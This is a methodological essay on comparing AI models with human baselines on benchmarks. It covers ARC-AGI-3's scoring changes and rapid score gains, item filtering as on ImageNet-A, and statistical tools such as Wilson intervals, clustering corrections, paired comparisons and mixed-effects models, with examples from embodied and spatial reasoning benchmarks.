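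The foundation gives two conflicting upper limits for the score on a single level. The formula in the paper squares a ratio of up to 1.15, which gives a maximum of 132%, whereas ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the maximum at 115%. A model's score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%, but credit above 100% on one level can make up for a weak result on another. If a model reaches the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, it can use more actions than the person on the last level and still score 100% for the game. The 115% limit allows up to about 20% more actions, and the paper's formula allows up to about 68% more.

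To save money, the foundation also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. Completing the level after that would earn less than 4% of its score, so the foundation considers the loss negligible. But the levels unlock in order, so a model stopped on one level presumably also loses its chance at the later ones, which are worth more. People had a time limit instead, so a slow learner who needed six times the baseline number of actions could continue to the next level.

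The score counts only actions that affect the game. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points, and so can a person within the time limit. The foundation chose this measure because it defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and the number of actions shows how much experience a player needed. Measuring cost would give a very different comparison. One of the best runs described below cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the fee for a human participant works out at about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

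### From the second-best person to the median

At launch, the human baseline $h$ for a level was the number of actions that the second-best person needed to complete it. In April 2026 the foundation changed $h$ to the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. If an even number of people completed it, $h$ is the higher of the two middle counts.

Suppose that five people complete a level in 12, 15, 20, 28 and 40 actions, and a model needs 30. Under the old rule the baseline is 15, so the model scores $(15/30)^2$, or 25%. Under the new rule the baseline is 20, so the same 30 actions score $(20/30)^2$, or 44%.

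The foundation gave luck as one reason for the change. In at least one level, players could finish in the fewest possible actions only if they made the right early choice, which they could not judge in advance. A baseline set by one of the best players can depend on such a choice. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a single level from 100% to 115%, because someone could easily beat the baseline on almost every level and still fall short of 100% overall after one weak level.

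The foundation reports that the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The increase is much smaller than the 19 points in the example, at least for the models, because a level that a model never completes scores zero under any baseline. The rule differs between versions of the paper, and the April edition is inconsistent. It gives the median in its account of scoring but still refers to the second-best person in a later passage on human efficiency.

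"Median" also needs care, because the ranking leaves out people who did not complete the level. With two or three finishers, the median under this rule is the second-best finisher, as before. In five of the 25 public games only two or three people finished, so the change did not affect the baseline for their last level. On bp35, the "median" person on the last level is one of the top two out of 14.

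### How an average person would score

By definition, a player who matches the human baseline on every level scores 100%. The average participant would score much less. In the example with five finishers, they would score 115%, 115%, 100%, 51% and 25% on the level, an average of 81%. If five other people had tried the level and failed, the average over all ten would be 41%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester at 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure because its models are scored against it, but the published data make 48% plausible. For five of the public games, the foundation lists how far each of ten players got. Their average score would have been at most 67%, the result if all of them had played as efficiently as the baseline. These five games were also easier than most, with a completion rate of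 56%.

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a critical online commentary on the paper, arrived at a wider range of 40–80% by reading values off the foundation's charts. The same commentary compares the launch announcement to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. According to momom2, the foundation defined human performance as 100% without working out how the average person did, then chose a formula that punishes anything below it.

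The first half of this criticism seems right. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also warned at the time that the announcement's figures for people and models were on different scales. "100%" was the share of games that at least two people had finished, while "below 1%" was a squared efficiency score. On that efficiency score, people would have got roughly 48%. This figure presumably comes from the public games and would be lower on the private ones where the foundation tests models. The gap was therefore about half as large as it looked, although models were still doing very badly.

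The foundation squares the ratio because it considers 50%, the score without squaring, too generous for a model that needs twice as many actions as a person, and because a model should not score well by trying everything until something works. These are good reasons if the aim is to tell whether a model has reached human efficiency, but poor ones if the aim is to measure progress from far below it. A model that improves from ten times the human number of actions to five times gains three points, while one that improves from twice the human number to the same number gains 75. As momom2 points out, the metric is most informative near the human level.

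The two sides also disagreed about the harness. The foundation gave every model the same short prompt, with no tools or special software, and momom2 thought that refusing a harness ruled out the obvious next step. The foundation had already defended this refusal in its paper with an experiment. In one version of the game tr87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97% with one that researchers at Duke University had developed on a few of the public games. In bp35, the same model scored 0% both times. The foundation concluded that such software contains its designers' solutions, which work on some games and fail on others. Chollet added that ordinary people manage without a harness.

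### How quickly the gap closed

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was about 0.5%. The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then raised the record to 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

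GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main results for it because the foundation was by then testing models in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The other, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, uses the company's own features to carry the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense the record of a long game.

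| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November–December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November–December 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The standard results in the last two rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The others come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness but evidently lists scores obtained with the provider's features.

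With its provider's features and the maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. On average, it needed 51.7% fewer per level. The foundation accepts that the model surpassed human efficiency on these games, but does not regard this as artificial general intelligence because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world.

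Many people compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the two results come from different harnesses and that her own publication had made the same comparison. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

It is less clear which harness gives the right comparison with people. The standard one is better for comparing companies because it treats all their models alike. But people remember what they were thinking when they made a move, while a model in the standard harness keeps only its notes. The provider's harness retains the model's reasoning, so it is arguably closer to the human conditions. A harness that lets the model write and run programs gives it tools the participants lacked, since they didn't have even a scratch pad. The foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra with a harness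 of this kind, and describes the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### A large gap is not a long distance

Models went from scoring below 1% on these games in March to human performance six months later. A reader in March could easily have taken the low score to mean that this would take many years. The models did improve, but several things had made them look further from human performance than they were at the start.

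Models that almost understand a game and models that understand nothing can both score close to zero. One reason is that the metric gives almost no credit for early progress. Another is that models seem to understand each game all at once. Once a leading model works out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people even after learning to finish the games.

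The results from October and November 2026 fit this pattern. Between October 7 and November 20, the foundation added nine models with ARC-AGI-3 scores. Four scored above 97% and five below 6%. One of the five, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's original set of puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may explain part of the split if the weaker models did not have the provider's features.

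Memory accounts for another part of the gap. With its provider's features, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. Most of this model's remaining gap in the standard harness came from limits on what it could retain between moves. Similar help did less for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI retained that model's reasoning and condensed long games, its score on the public games rose only from 13.3% to 38.3%, so it evidently had other weaknesses as well.

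In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got a much higher score from that older model by using a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and plan its moves with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way. Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80% with the model at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, which people could not do. The games were also public, so any designer could study them beforehand. Still, the difference between 13% and 95% is far too large to come from reruns alone. The model could already do much of what the games required once someone else supplied the method.

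In July, the gap on the public games was 87 points for a model in one harness and 5 points for the same model in another. A forecast of when models would catch up had to consider what was stopping them, and the score alone gave little information about that. A gap of 90 points can close in months if a company can add what is missing, such as a better memory, in its next release, while a gap of 10 points might last for years if it comes from a skill that nobody knows how to train.

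### Keeping the items that a model fails

The games in ARC-AGI-3 had to be possible for people and nearly impossible for random play. Judging by the foundation's description of its procedure, it did not discard individual games because a particular leading model had solved them. But it ran early tests with AI agents and used the results to guide the design, so it may have indirectly selected games by how well AI performed.

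Other benchmark makers collect candidate items, run a current model on them and keep those it gets wrong. This saves effort, since nobody learns much from items that every model passes, but it means that part of the gap between humans and models comes from how the items were chosen.

Suppose that people answer 90% of the candidate items correctly and a model answers 60%, a gap of 30 points. The benchmark's makers then keep only the items that people got right and the model got wrong. Scored on those same answers, people get 100% and the model gets 0%, so selection alone has widened the gap to 100 points.

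Suppose a second model would also have answered 60% of the candidates correctly. If its mistakes are independent of the first model's, it will score 60% on the finished benchmark. Readers will see an improvement from 0% to 60%, although the two models are equally good. In practice, models tend to make similar mistakes, so the second model will usually score less than 60%. The more it resembles the model used as the filter, the closer its score will be to zero.

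The first model, which was used to filter the items, might also score above zero if someone ran it again. Many models answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and some of its failures will have been bad luck. If it had a 60% chance of success on every item, it would score about 60% on the items it had failed before, whereas if it always failed the same items, it would score 0% again. Makers can measure this by running the filter model again after selecting the items.

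ImageNet-A is an example from image recognition. Hendrycks and colleagues released this set of 7,500 photographs, covering 200 of ImageNet's categories, in 2019. They collected images from the web, removed those that a standard classifier called ResNet-50 recognised, and picked clear examples from the rest by hand. ResNet-50 therefore scores about zero on it.

Two years later, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared their model, CLIP, with ResNet-101, a larger relative of the classifier used as the filter. CLIP had learned from pictures and captions on the web instead of ImageNet's labelled photographs. On the original ImageNet test, both models scored 76.2%. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-101 scored 2.7% and CLIP scored 77.1%.

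CLIP scored 74 points higher than ResNet-101 on ImageNet-A but no higher on ImageNet, and the real improvement in image recognition lies somewhere between those results. CLIP was better at recognising objects in unfamiliar kinds of pictures. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects at odd angles that nobody had filtered against a model, it scored 72.3% against ResNet-101's 32.6%, a lead of 40 points. Filtering probably explains part of the larger lead on ImageNet-A, because it removed pictures that ResNet-50 and similar models tend to classify correctly and left many that CLIP tends to classify correctly. But the photographs in the two sets differ in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole 34-point difference between the leads to filtering.

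Such filtering is still useful for finding a model's weaknesses, and a benchmark of hard items stays useful for longer. The makers should name the model they used as the filter and leave it out of the comparison with people, or at least mark its score. They should also keep a random sample of the candidate items, drawn before filtering, and test people and models on it. In the example above, the gap on that sample would be 30 points, compared with 100 on the finished benchmark, and the second model would score the same as the first. A few hundred items are enough, and the makers already have the human and model answers from the filtering.

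## Calculating the gap and its uncertainty

The human-model gap is the difference between the human and model scores, but published scores often can't be subtracted directly. They may be based on different items or averaged in different ways.

### Using the same items

*BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 4,469 questions about images and videos. It covers 14 skills that a household robot would need, such as pointing to an object, planning a path or choosing the next step of a chore. People scored 89.4%, and the best of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 52%.

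The human and GPT-5 scores come from different sets of questions. Five volunteers took a short version with 40 randomly chosen questions for each of the 14 skills, 560 in all, while GPT-5 took the full benchmark. A random subset is fair on average, but it can be a little easier or harder than the whole. For a model like GPT-5, the score on 560 questions would rarely differ from the full score by more than 4 points, which is small compared with the 37-point gap. On the 40 questions for a single skill, the difference could reach 15 points. That is still too small to explain GPT-5's results, since it trails people by at least 22 points on every skill. If a model trailed by only 10 points on one skill, though, the choice of questions might explain the whole gap.

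Removing this uncertainty takes almost no work, because anyone with GPT-5's answers can rescore it on just the questions that people answered. The same fix works when comparing a new model's score on all of VSI-Bench with a human baseline from 400 of its questions.

The two BEAR averages also weight the skills differently. The human figure is the plain average of 15 scores, one for each skill and one for a set of longer tasks. For models, Qi and colleagues group the scores into six categories and average those. Using a plain average for GPT-5 too gives it 54.1% and narrows the gap from 37 points to 35.

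The mismatch may be bigger on the longer tasks. Each of the 35 tasks contains several questions, and a model gets credit for a task only if it answers all of them correctly. GPT-5 scored 40%. The human score is 92.5%, but five people each doing all 35 tasks could not have produced that figure, because the closest possible score is 162 out of 175, or 92.6%. Perhaps they answered 40 separate questions instead and got 37 right. If so, and if a typical task has six questions, people who get 92.5% of questions right would complete about 63% of the tasks. The gap on these tasks would then be 23 points instead of 52.

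Changing the answer format can distort the gap between humans and models more than using a random subset of questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the reports that three AI companies published with their models in spring 2025. All three used a test on solving problems in virology experiments. The experts' score comes from a version in which the test-taker must identify every correct statement, but OpenAI's report used an easier version with a single correct option. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one. Comparing the 59% with the experts' score would therefore overstate the model's relative performance by about 15 points.

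### Correcting for chance

A fair measure of progress starts from the chance level. Let $m$ be the model's score, $h$ the human baseline and $c$ the chance level. The model's share of the human margin over chance is

$$\frac{m-c}{h-c}.$$

A model's score can be expressed as the share of the distance between chance and human performance that it covers, so a model that does no better than chance gets 0 and one that matches people gets 1. The first model on Room-to-Room scored 20.4%, while random movement scored 13.2% and people scored 86.4%, so its share is 7.2/73.2, or about 10%. Dividing 20.4 by 86.4 gives 24%, more than twice as much, because it ignores the score for random movement.

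The result is only as reliable as the estimate of the chance level. If Anderson and colleagues had used a more aimless random agent that scored 3%, the same model would have covered 21% of the margin. The problem is worse in BEAR. On its path-planning questions, people scored 83.5% and GPT-5 scored 50.2%, but the paper gives the score for random choice as 28% in one table and 50% in another. If chance is 28%, GPT-5 has covered 40% of the human margin, but if it is 50%, GPT-5 has covered less than 1%. The 28% figure is more plausible, because most other models scored between 26% and 43%, and it would be odd if nearly all of them did worse than guessing.

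Chance correction fails when people score close to chance. In FriendBench's text version, people scored 49.9% on a test where guessing earns 50%, so the formula divides by a number close to zero and the result is meaningless. When chance levels differ between tasks, it is better to correct each task's score before averaging.

Even when everyone agrees on the scores, different measures can rank the gaps differently. These are four of BEAR's skills, all with a chance level of 25%:

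| Skill | People | GPT-5 | Gap in points | Share of human margin | GPT-5's error rate relative to people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating objects | 94.5% | 72.3% | 22 | 68% | 5.0 times |
| Following the progress of a task | 87.5% | 59.7% | 28 | 55% | 3.2 times |
| Judging a robot gripper's path | 96.5% | 67.0% | 30 | 59% | 9.4 times |
| Judging relative direction | 88.5% | 47.0% | 42 | 35% | 4.6 times |

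Measured in points, GPT-5 is closest to people at locating objects and furthest behind at judging direction. Measured by error rate, it is closest at following a task and furthest behind on the gripper's path. The error-rate gap is also larger for locating objects than for judging direction.

Points are best for showing how many more tasks a person would complete. Error rates matter more when each mistake does damage, as when a robot drops things, but their ratio is unstable when people make few mistakes. If each volunteer answered all 40 gripper questions, the human error rate of 3.5% comes from seven wrong answers out of 200. Three more wrong answers would have cut the ratio of model to human error rates from 9.4 to 6.6. A paper that reports the human, model and chance scores lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

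### An interval for the human score

In ALFRED's human study, people completed 91 of 100 household tasks. Another 100 attempts would probably have given a slightly different number, and a confidence interval expresses how different. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true success rate in 95% of repeated studies. The Wilson interval, which suits success rates, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

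where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of attempts and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p=0.91$ and $n=100$, it runs from 84% to 95%.

Many papers use a simpler formula, $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which works badly near 0% and 100%. When people get everything right, it gives an interval of zero width. On VSI-Bench, people correctly answered all 50 of their questions about order of appearance, and the Wilson interval for that result is 93% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated many small benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which take a line or two of code.

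The Wilson interval assumes that the 100 attempts are independent, but ALFRED's came from five people who did 20 tasks each. If one of them was unusually good with the simulator, that person's 20 results all lean the same way. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike one person's results are. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. It is 0 if everyone is equally able and 1 if each person either always succeeds or always fails. With $k$ attempts per person, $n$ attempts contain as much information as this many independent ones:

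$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.05, which at this level of success means that people's true success rates typically differ from the average by about 6 points. The effective sample is then $100/(1+19\times0.05)$, or about 51 attempts, and the Wilson interval widens to 80–96%. A model's success rate of 95% on ALFRED's tasks would still fall inside that interval, so we couldn't conclude from this study that the model was better than people.

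The value of 0.05 for $\rho$ is an assumption, and five people are too few to check it. If $\rho$ were 0.2, the effective sample would be about 21 and the interval 72–98%. More tasks per person would not help much, because the effective sample from five people can't exceed $5/\rho$, which is 100 attempts if $\rho$ is 0.05.

Items can be alike in the same way, as when several questions concern one video. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the true one) for models on reading tests with several questions per passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error on one test but raised it by only a tenth on another. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) had language models play the same games repeatedly. Intervals that allowed for the repetition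 were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals that ignored it. Ignoring such groups is common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found in 2026 that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40–60%.

### Comparing people and models item by item

The gap has its own interval, and it is usually narrower if people and the model answered the same items. Suppose that one person and one model answer the same 100 questions, and the person gets 80 right and the model 70:

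| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 65 | 15 |
| Person wrong | 5 | 15 |

Treating the scores as two separate samples gives a standard error for the gap of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}+\frac{0.7\times0.3}{100}}\approx0.061.$$

The 95% interval around the 10-point gap then runs from −2 to 22 points, so the two might be equally good.

A paired comparison takes the difference on each question instead. It is +1 on the 15 questions that only the person got right, −1 on the 5 that only the model got right, and 0 on the other 80. The average difference is still 10 points, but its standard error is

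$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20-0.10^2}{100}}\approx0.044,$$

and the interval runs from about 1 to 19 points. If the person and the model were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4% of the time.

Pairing narrows the interval here because the people and the model did badly on many of the same questions, so an unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both scores and leaves the gap mostly unchanged. The correlation between their results in this example is about 0.5, the value Miller uses to illustrate a comparison of two models. The correlation between people and a model may be lower. If the questions that were hard for people tended to be easy for the model, pairing would widen the interval, and the wider interval would still be the correct one to report.

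When the human score on each question is an average over several volunteers, the same method works with the difference between that average and the model's score. Bowyer and colleagues found that paired intervals are also too narrow with only a few dozen questions, and they recommend a Bayesian version. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, automates paired and clustered comparisons between models. Researchers could presumably adapt its paired comparison to human answers, but they would have to account for differences between people separately.

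### Treating both people and items as samples

The interval in that example accounts for chance in which questions were asked, but not in which person took the test. ImageNet's 5.1% human error rate has the same problem because it comes from one annotator and 1,500 photographs. A Wilson interval of 4.1–6.3% describes how that annotator might do on other photographs, but it can't be converted into an interval for people in general.

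With enough participants, researchers can allow for both kinds of luck in one analysis, called a mixed-effects model. A basic version for right-or-wrong answers is

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=\mu+\beta M_i+u_i+v_j.$$

$P_{ij}$ is the chance that test-taker $i$ gets item $j$ right, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. $M_i$ is 1 for the AI model and 0 for a person, so $\beta$ is the gap. $u_i$ is how much better or worse than average a person is (it is 0 for the AI model), and $v_j$ is how easy the item is. These last two are random effects, which means the analysis treats the people and items as draws from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. If $\beta$ is −1 and an average person gets an item right 90% of the time, the AI model gets it right 77% of the time.

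The basic version assumes that the same items are hard for people and for the AI model. If they aren't, it needs another term that lets each item's difficulty differ between people and the model. Without that term, the interval for $\beta$ will usually be too narrow. Five people are enough to run such an analysis but too few to show how much people vary.

Whether to treat items as a sample is also a choice, and it depends on the claim. If people and the model answer every item in a benchmark, and the claim concerns only that benchmark, the uncertainty in the gap doesn't need to account for which items were chosen. It does once someone uses the result to argue that a model navigates or recognises objects as well as people do, because the items are then a sample of all those the makers could have written.

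### More people or more items

Recruiting and training a participant costs money before the first answer arrives, which tempts researchers to get hundreds of answers from a few people. Suppose it costs $10 to bring in each person and $0.50 for each answer, and the budget is $1,000. With $\rho=0.05$, three ways to spend it are:

| Design | Answers | Effective sample | 95% interval for a score of 80% |
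|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, 380 items each | 1,900 | 95 | about ±8 points |
| 50 people, 20 items each | 1,000 | 513 | about ±3.5 points |
| 95 people, 1 item each | 95 | 95 | about ±8 points |

The design with 5 people yields 20 times as many answers as the one with 95 and is no more precise. If $c_p$ is the cost of bringing in a person and $c_a$ the cost of an answer, the best number of items per person is

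$$\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_a}\times\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}},$$

which comes to about 20 here. If people differed more, with $\rho=0.2$, it would be about 9. Experts who are expensive to recruit should each answer more items than crowd workers.

These figures assume that each answer is to a different item. If all 50 people answered the same 20 items, the human average would depend heavily on which 20 the researchers had picked. Miller calculates a similar trade-off for models that answer each question several times. When difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second answer to every question cuts the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) by a third, and unlimited answers cut it by two thirds. Doubling the number of questions cuts it by half. The same arithmetic applies to people, except that people also differ from one another.

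Some overlap in the items participants answer is still useful. Majority votes and inter-rater agreement require several answers to the same item, and a mixed-effects model can't separate a participant's weakness from the difficulty of their items unless participants share some of them. A reasonable plan is to give everyone a few common items and spread the rest as widely as possible.

The smallest gap that matters should determine how much data to collect. In one of Miller's examples, a comparison of two models on 198 questions, with one answer per question from each model, would reliably detect only a gap of 13 points or more. With ten answers per question from each model, it would detect a gap of 7.5 points. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 1,000 questions, even with no randomness in the answers. Most human baselines are much smaller than that, so they can confirm that a model is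 far behind people but not that it is slightly ahead.

### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets two levels of compliance for reporting human baselines. The minimum includes saying who took part, summarizing their scores, and stating how much time they had and what resources they could use. Full credit also requires details such as a measure of uncertainty, how the researchers motivated participants and how long a typical question took. When a test uses only some of a benchmark's items, the report must give the original number of items and explain how the developer chose the subset. All of this must appear in the developer's own report, even if the benchmark's makers have already published it.

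The requirement to put everything in one document addresses a problem that Reed and colleagues found in three companies' reporting of virology test results. Google DeepMind's report gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals. A reader could not have calculated an interval for the gap from any of the three.

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, approach the question from psychology. They ask researchers to allow for differences between human and machine cognition, match the human and machine trials, and follow good practice for experiments on people. Good practice includes running a pilot, presenting the trials in random order and keeping members of the research team out of the sample. They also recommend reporting time per trial, the kinds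 of mistakes people made and how much participants varied, measured by the agreement between them, a standard deviation or a 95% interval.

In their own study, Cowley and colleagues had 134 people on Mechanical Turk learn to sort unfamiliar computer-generated objects into classes, sometimes from a single example. They chose 200 trials to represent a much larger set and collected 50 responses to each. On hard trials with five examples per class, people scored 71.9% and a standard image classifier scored 79.6%. With only one example, people scored 70.4% and the classifier fell to 36.7%, a reversal that an average over all trials would have hidden.

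The study's intervals are probably too narrow, though. On easy trials with five examples per class, people scored 94.6%, with a 95% interval of 94.3–94.8%, which is about what one would get by assuming that every answer came from a different person. With $\rho=0.05$, the answers from 134 people are equivalent to at most 2,680 independent answers, and the interval would be about 93.7–95.4%. The correction is too small to affect the main findings, but it would matter when comparing scores half a point apart. Cowley and colleagues have published their experimental data, so others can redo the calculation. STREAM's criteria for human baselines don't include reporting individual answers. A table listing each answer with an anonymous code for the person, the item and whether the answer was right would let readers check the interval and compare a new model on the same items.

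## What the gap shows about task difficulty

A wide human lead over models doesn't prove that a task is hard. If nearly everyone can do the task, it is easy for people, and the lead only shows that certain models found it hard under the conditions of the test. A low score can also be the benchmark's fault, if a question is unclear or the answer key is wrong. Reading the human and model scores together helps to separate these explanations:

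| People | Models | What it may mean | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The models lack an ability that people have, or they got worse input or an awkward answer format | Change the input or format, look at each task separately, test newer models |
| High | High | The task is easy for both, the scoring is generous, or the models use shortcuts | Score a weak model, and a model that can't see the images |
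| Low | High | The models are better, the people lacked knowledge or time, or the models have learned the key's mistakes | Test better-qualified people and recheck the key |
| Low | Low | The task is hard for both, or it is faulty | See whether careful people agree on an answer, and whether the key matches it |

"High" and "low" are relative to the chance level.

### Easy for people, hard for models

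*EmbodiedEval* (Cheng, Tu et al., 2025) tests models on 328 tasks in 125 simulated homes, shops, gyms and offices. The agent sees the scene from its own viewpoint and picks each action from a list, such as moving to a nearby point, handing someone an object or answering a question. It is allowed 24 steps per task, and an expert needs about 11 on average.

People who were new to the tasks succeeded in 319 of 328 attempts (97.3%), using the same views and actions as the models. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 25.0% of the tasks, and random choice completed 5.5%. Because people succeeded so often and at least three reviewers had checked each task, impossible tasks and wrong answer keys can explain very little of the gap.

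The detailed results show more clearly than the overall result what was hard for GPT-4o. It correctly answered 36% of the questions about objects and scenes but completed only 10% of the tasks that involved handling objects. People completed 98% of those tasks. On interaction tasks, 40% of GPT-4o's actions were attempts to interact with something, about the same share as for the random agent, and fewer than 10% of GPT-4o's attempts worked. People tried to interact half as often, and 97% of their attempts worked. GPT-4o apparently had trouble telling when an action was possible, for example when it was close enough to a person to hand something over.

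Cheng and colleagues also varied how many past images Gemini 1.5 Flash received. More images lowered its scores in every category except spatial questions, so part of the difficulty for that model was handling a long series of images.

These results date from January 2025, and at least some embodied tasks have become much easier for models since then. On the interactive tasks of *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), GPT-5.5 reached 83.2% success, although people did better. On the same benchmark's offline questions, people scored 85.9 and GPT-5.5 scored 57.7. The tasks differ from EmbodiedEval's, so we can't tell how GPT-5.5 would score on that benchmark, but GPT-4o's 25% is no longer a good guide to what models can do.

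Other embodied tasks are still hard for the newest models. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), an agent operates a robot at a workbench that it sees through three cameras. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 35.7% of the 35 tasks, though it averaged 62.5 out of 100 for partial progress. Neither figure measures how hard the tasks are for people, who might also struggle to control a robot through three cameras.

### One average, several kinds of difficulty

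A benchmark's average can combine tasks from different rows of the table. SpatialGen-Bench, which Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Show, Don't Tell*, assembled from existing benchmarks, has 470 items in 14 spatial tasks. (This is a different team from those behind AVI-Bench and *Embodied First Exam*.) People scored 87.8%. GPT-5.4 scored 61.0%, the best of 31 systems, some of which answered in text and others by drawing on the image. Here are six of the tasks:

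| Task | People | GPT-5.4 | Best system on that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Planning a robot's path | 90.0% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Comparing sizes | 97.1% | 74.3% | 94.3% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 63.3% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| Checking a spatial relation | 88.6% | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| Taking another viewpoint | 91.4% | 31.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5.4 matches people on navigation but trails them by 60 points on taking another viewpoint, so its average gap of 27 points is far from the gap on either task. Choosing the best system for each of the 14 tasks raises the average score to 74.5% and halves the gap. Luck inflates that score, because each choice is made from 31 systems using only 25–40 items, but specialised models clearly do better than GPT-5.4 on several tasks.

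GPT-5.4 got 15 of 35 spatial relations questions right, or 42.9%, while guessing would earn about 50% because the questions are true-or-false. The models that answered in text had to do so without writing out any reasoning. On SiT-Bench, letting DeepSeek-V3.2 reason first raised its score by 7 points, so some of GPT-5.4's failures may also come from having to answer immediately.

The answer format can matter even more. SenseNova-Vision, a model that can produce text and images, answered every item both ways. On questions about which of two points was closer to the camera, it was right 33% of the time in text and 83% of the time when it drew a map of the distances and software read the answer from the map. The low text score is therefore poor evidence that the model couldn't perceive depth.

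The effect was reversed on size comparisons, where the model's score fell from 74% in text to 11% in drawings. The software could read an answer in only five of the model's 35 drawings, and four of those five were right. A reader who saw only the 11% would conclude that comparing sizes was very hard for this model.

Wang and colleagues don't describe the people who took their test, which makes small gaps hard to interpret. This omission matters less for the 60-point gap on viewpoints, since almost any group of adults who understood the questions would presumably beat 31%.

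Poor input may explain much of the wide gap in another study. *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) used films that show only moving dots at a person's joints. Given three possible actions, people chose the right one 93% of the time and models 34–41% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Only two people took the test, but that matters little when the gap is over 50 points.

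The models, however, received only eight consecutive frames from the middle of each clip, each 128 pixels wide. At 30 frames a second, eight frames cover about a quarter of a second, in which a dance may look much like a walk. If the two people watched the whole clips, some of the gap comes from the frames the models weren't given. Showing people the same eight frames would be an easy way to check.

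Even when the conditions are fair, a wide gap is little help in predicting how long it will last, as ARC-AGI-3 showed. The gap may also be partly due to how the items were selected, if the benchmark's makers kept those that a model failed.

### Both high or both low

When people and models both do well, the task may be easy or the scoring may be generous. On SpatialGen-Bench's path-planning task, people and the best model both scored 90%. A path counts as correct if it stays within 0.4 of the reference path, with the image one unit wide and one unit high. This is so lenient that Janus-Pro-7B, which scored 32% overall, passed half the path-planning items. The tie at 90% therefore doesn't show that the best model plans paths as precisely as people do. Shortcuts can also inflate scores, as they did on VSI-Bench, where a model scored well above chance without seeing any videos.

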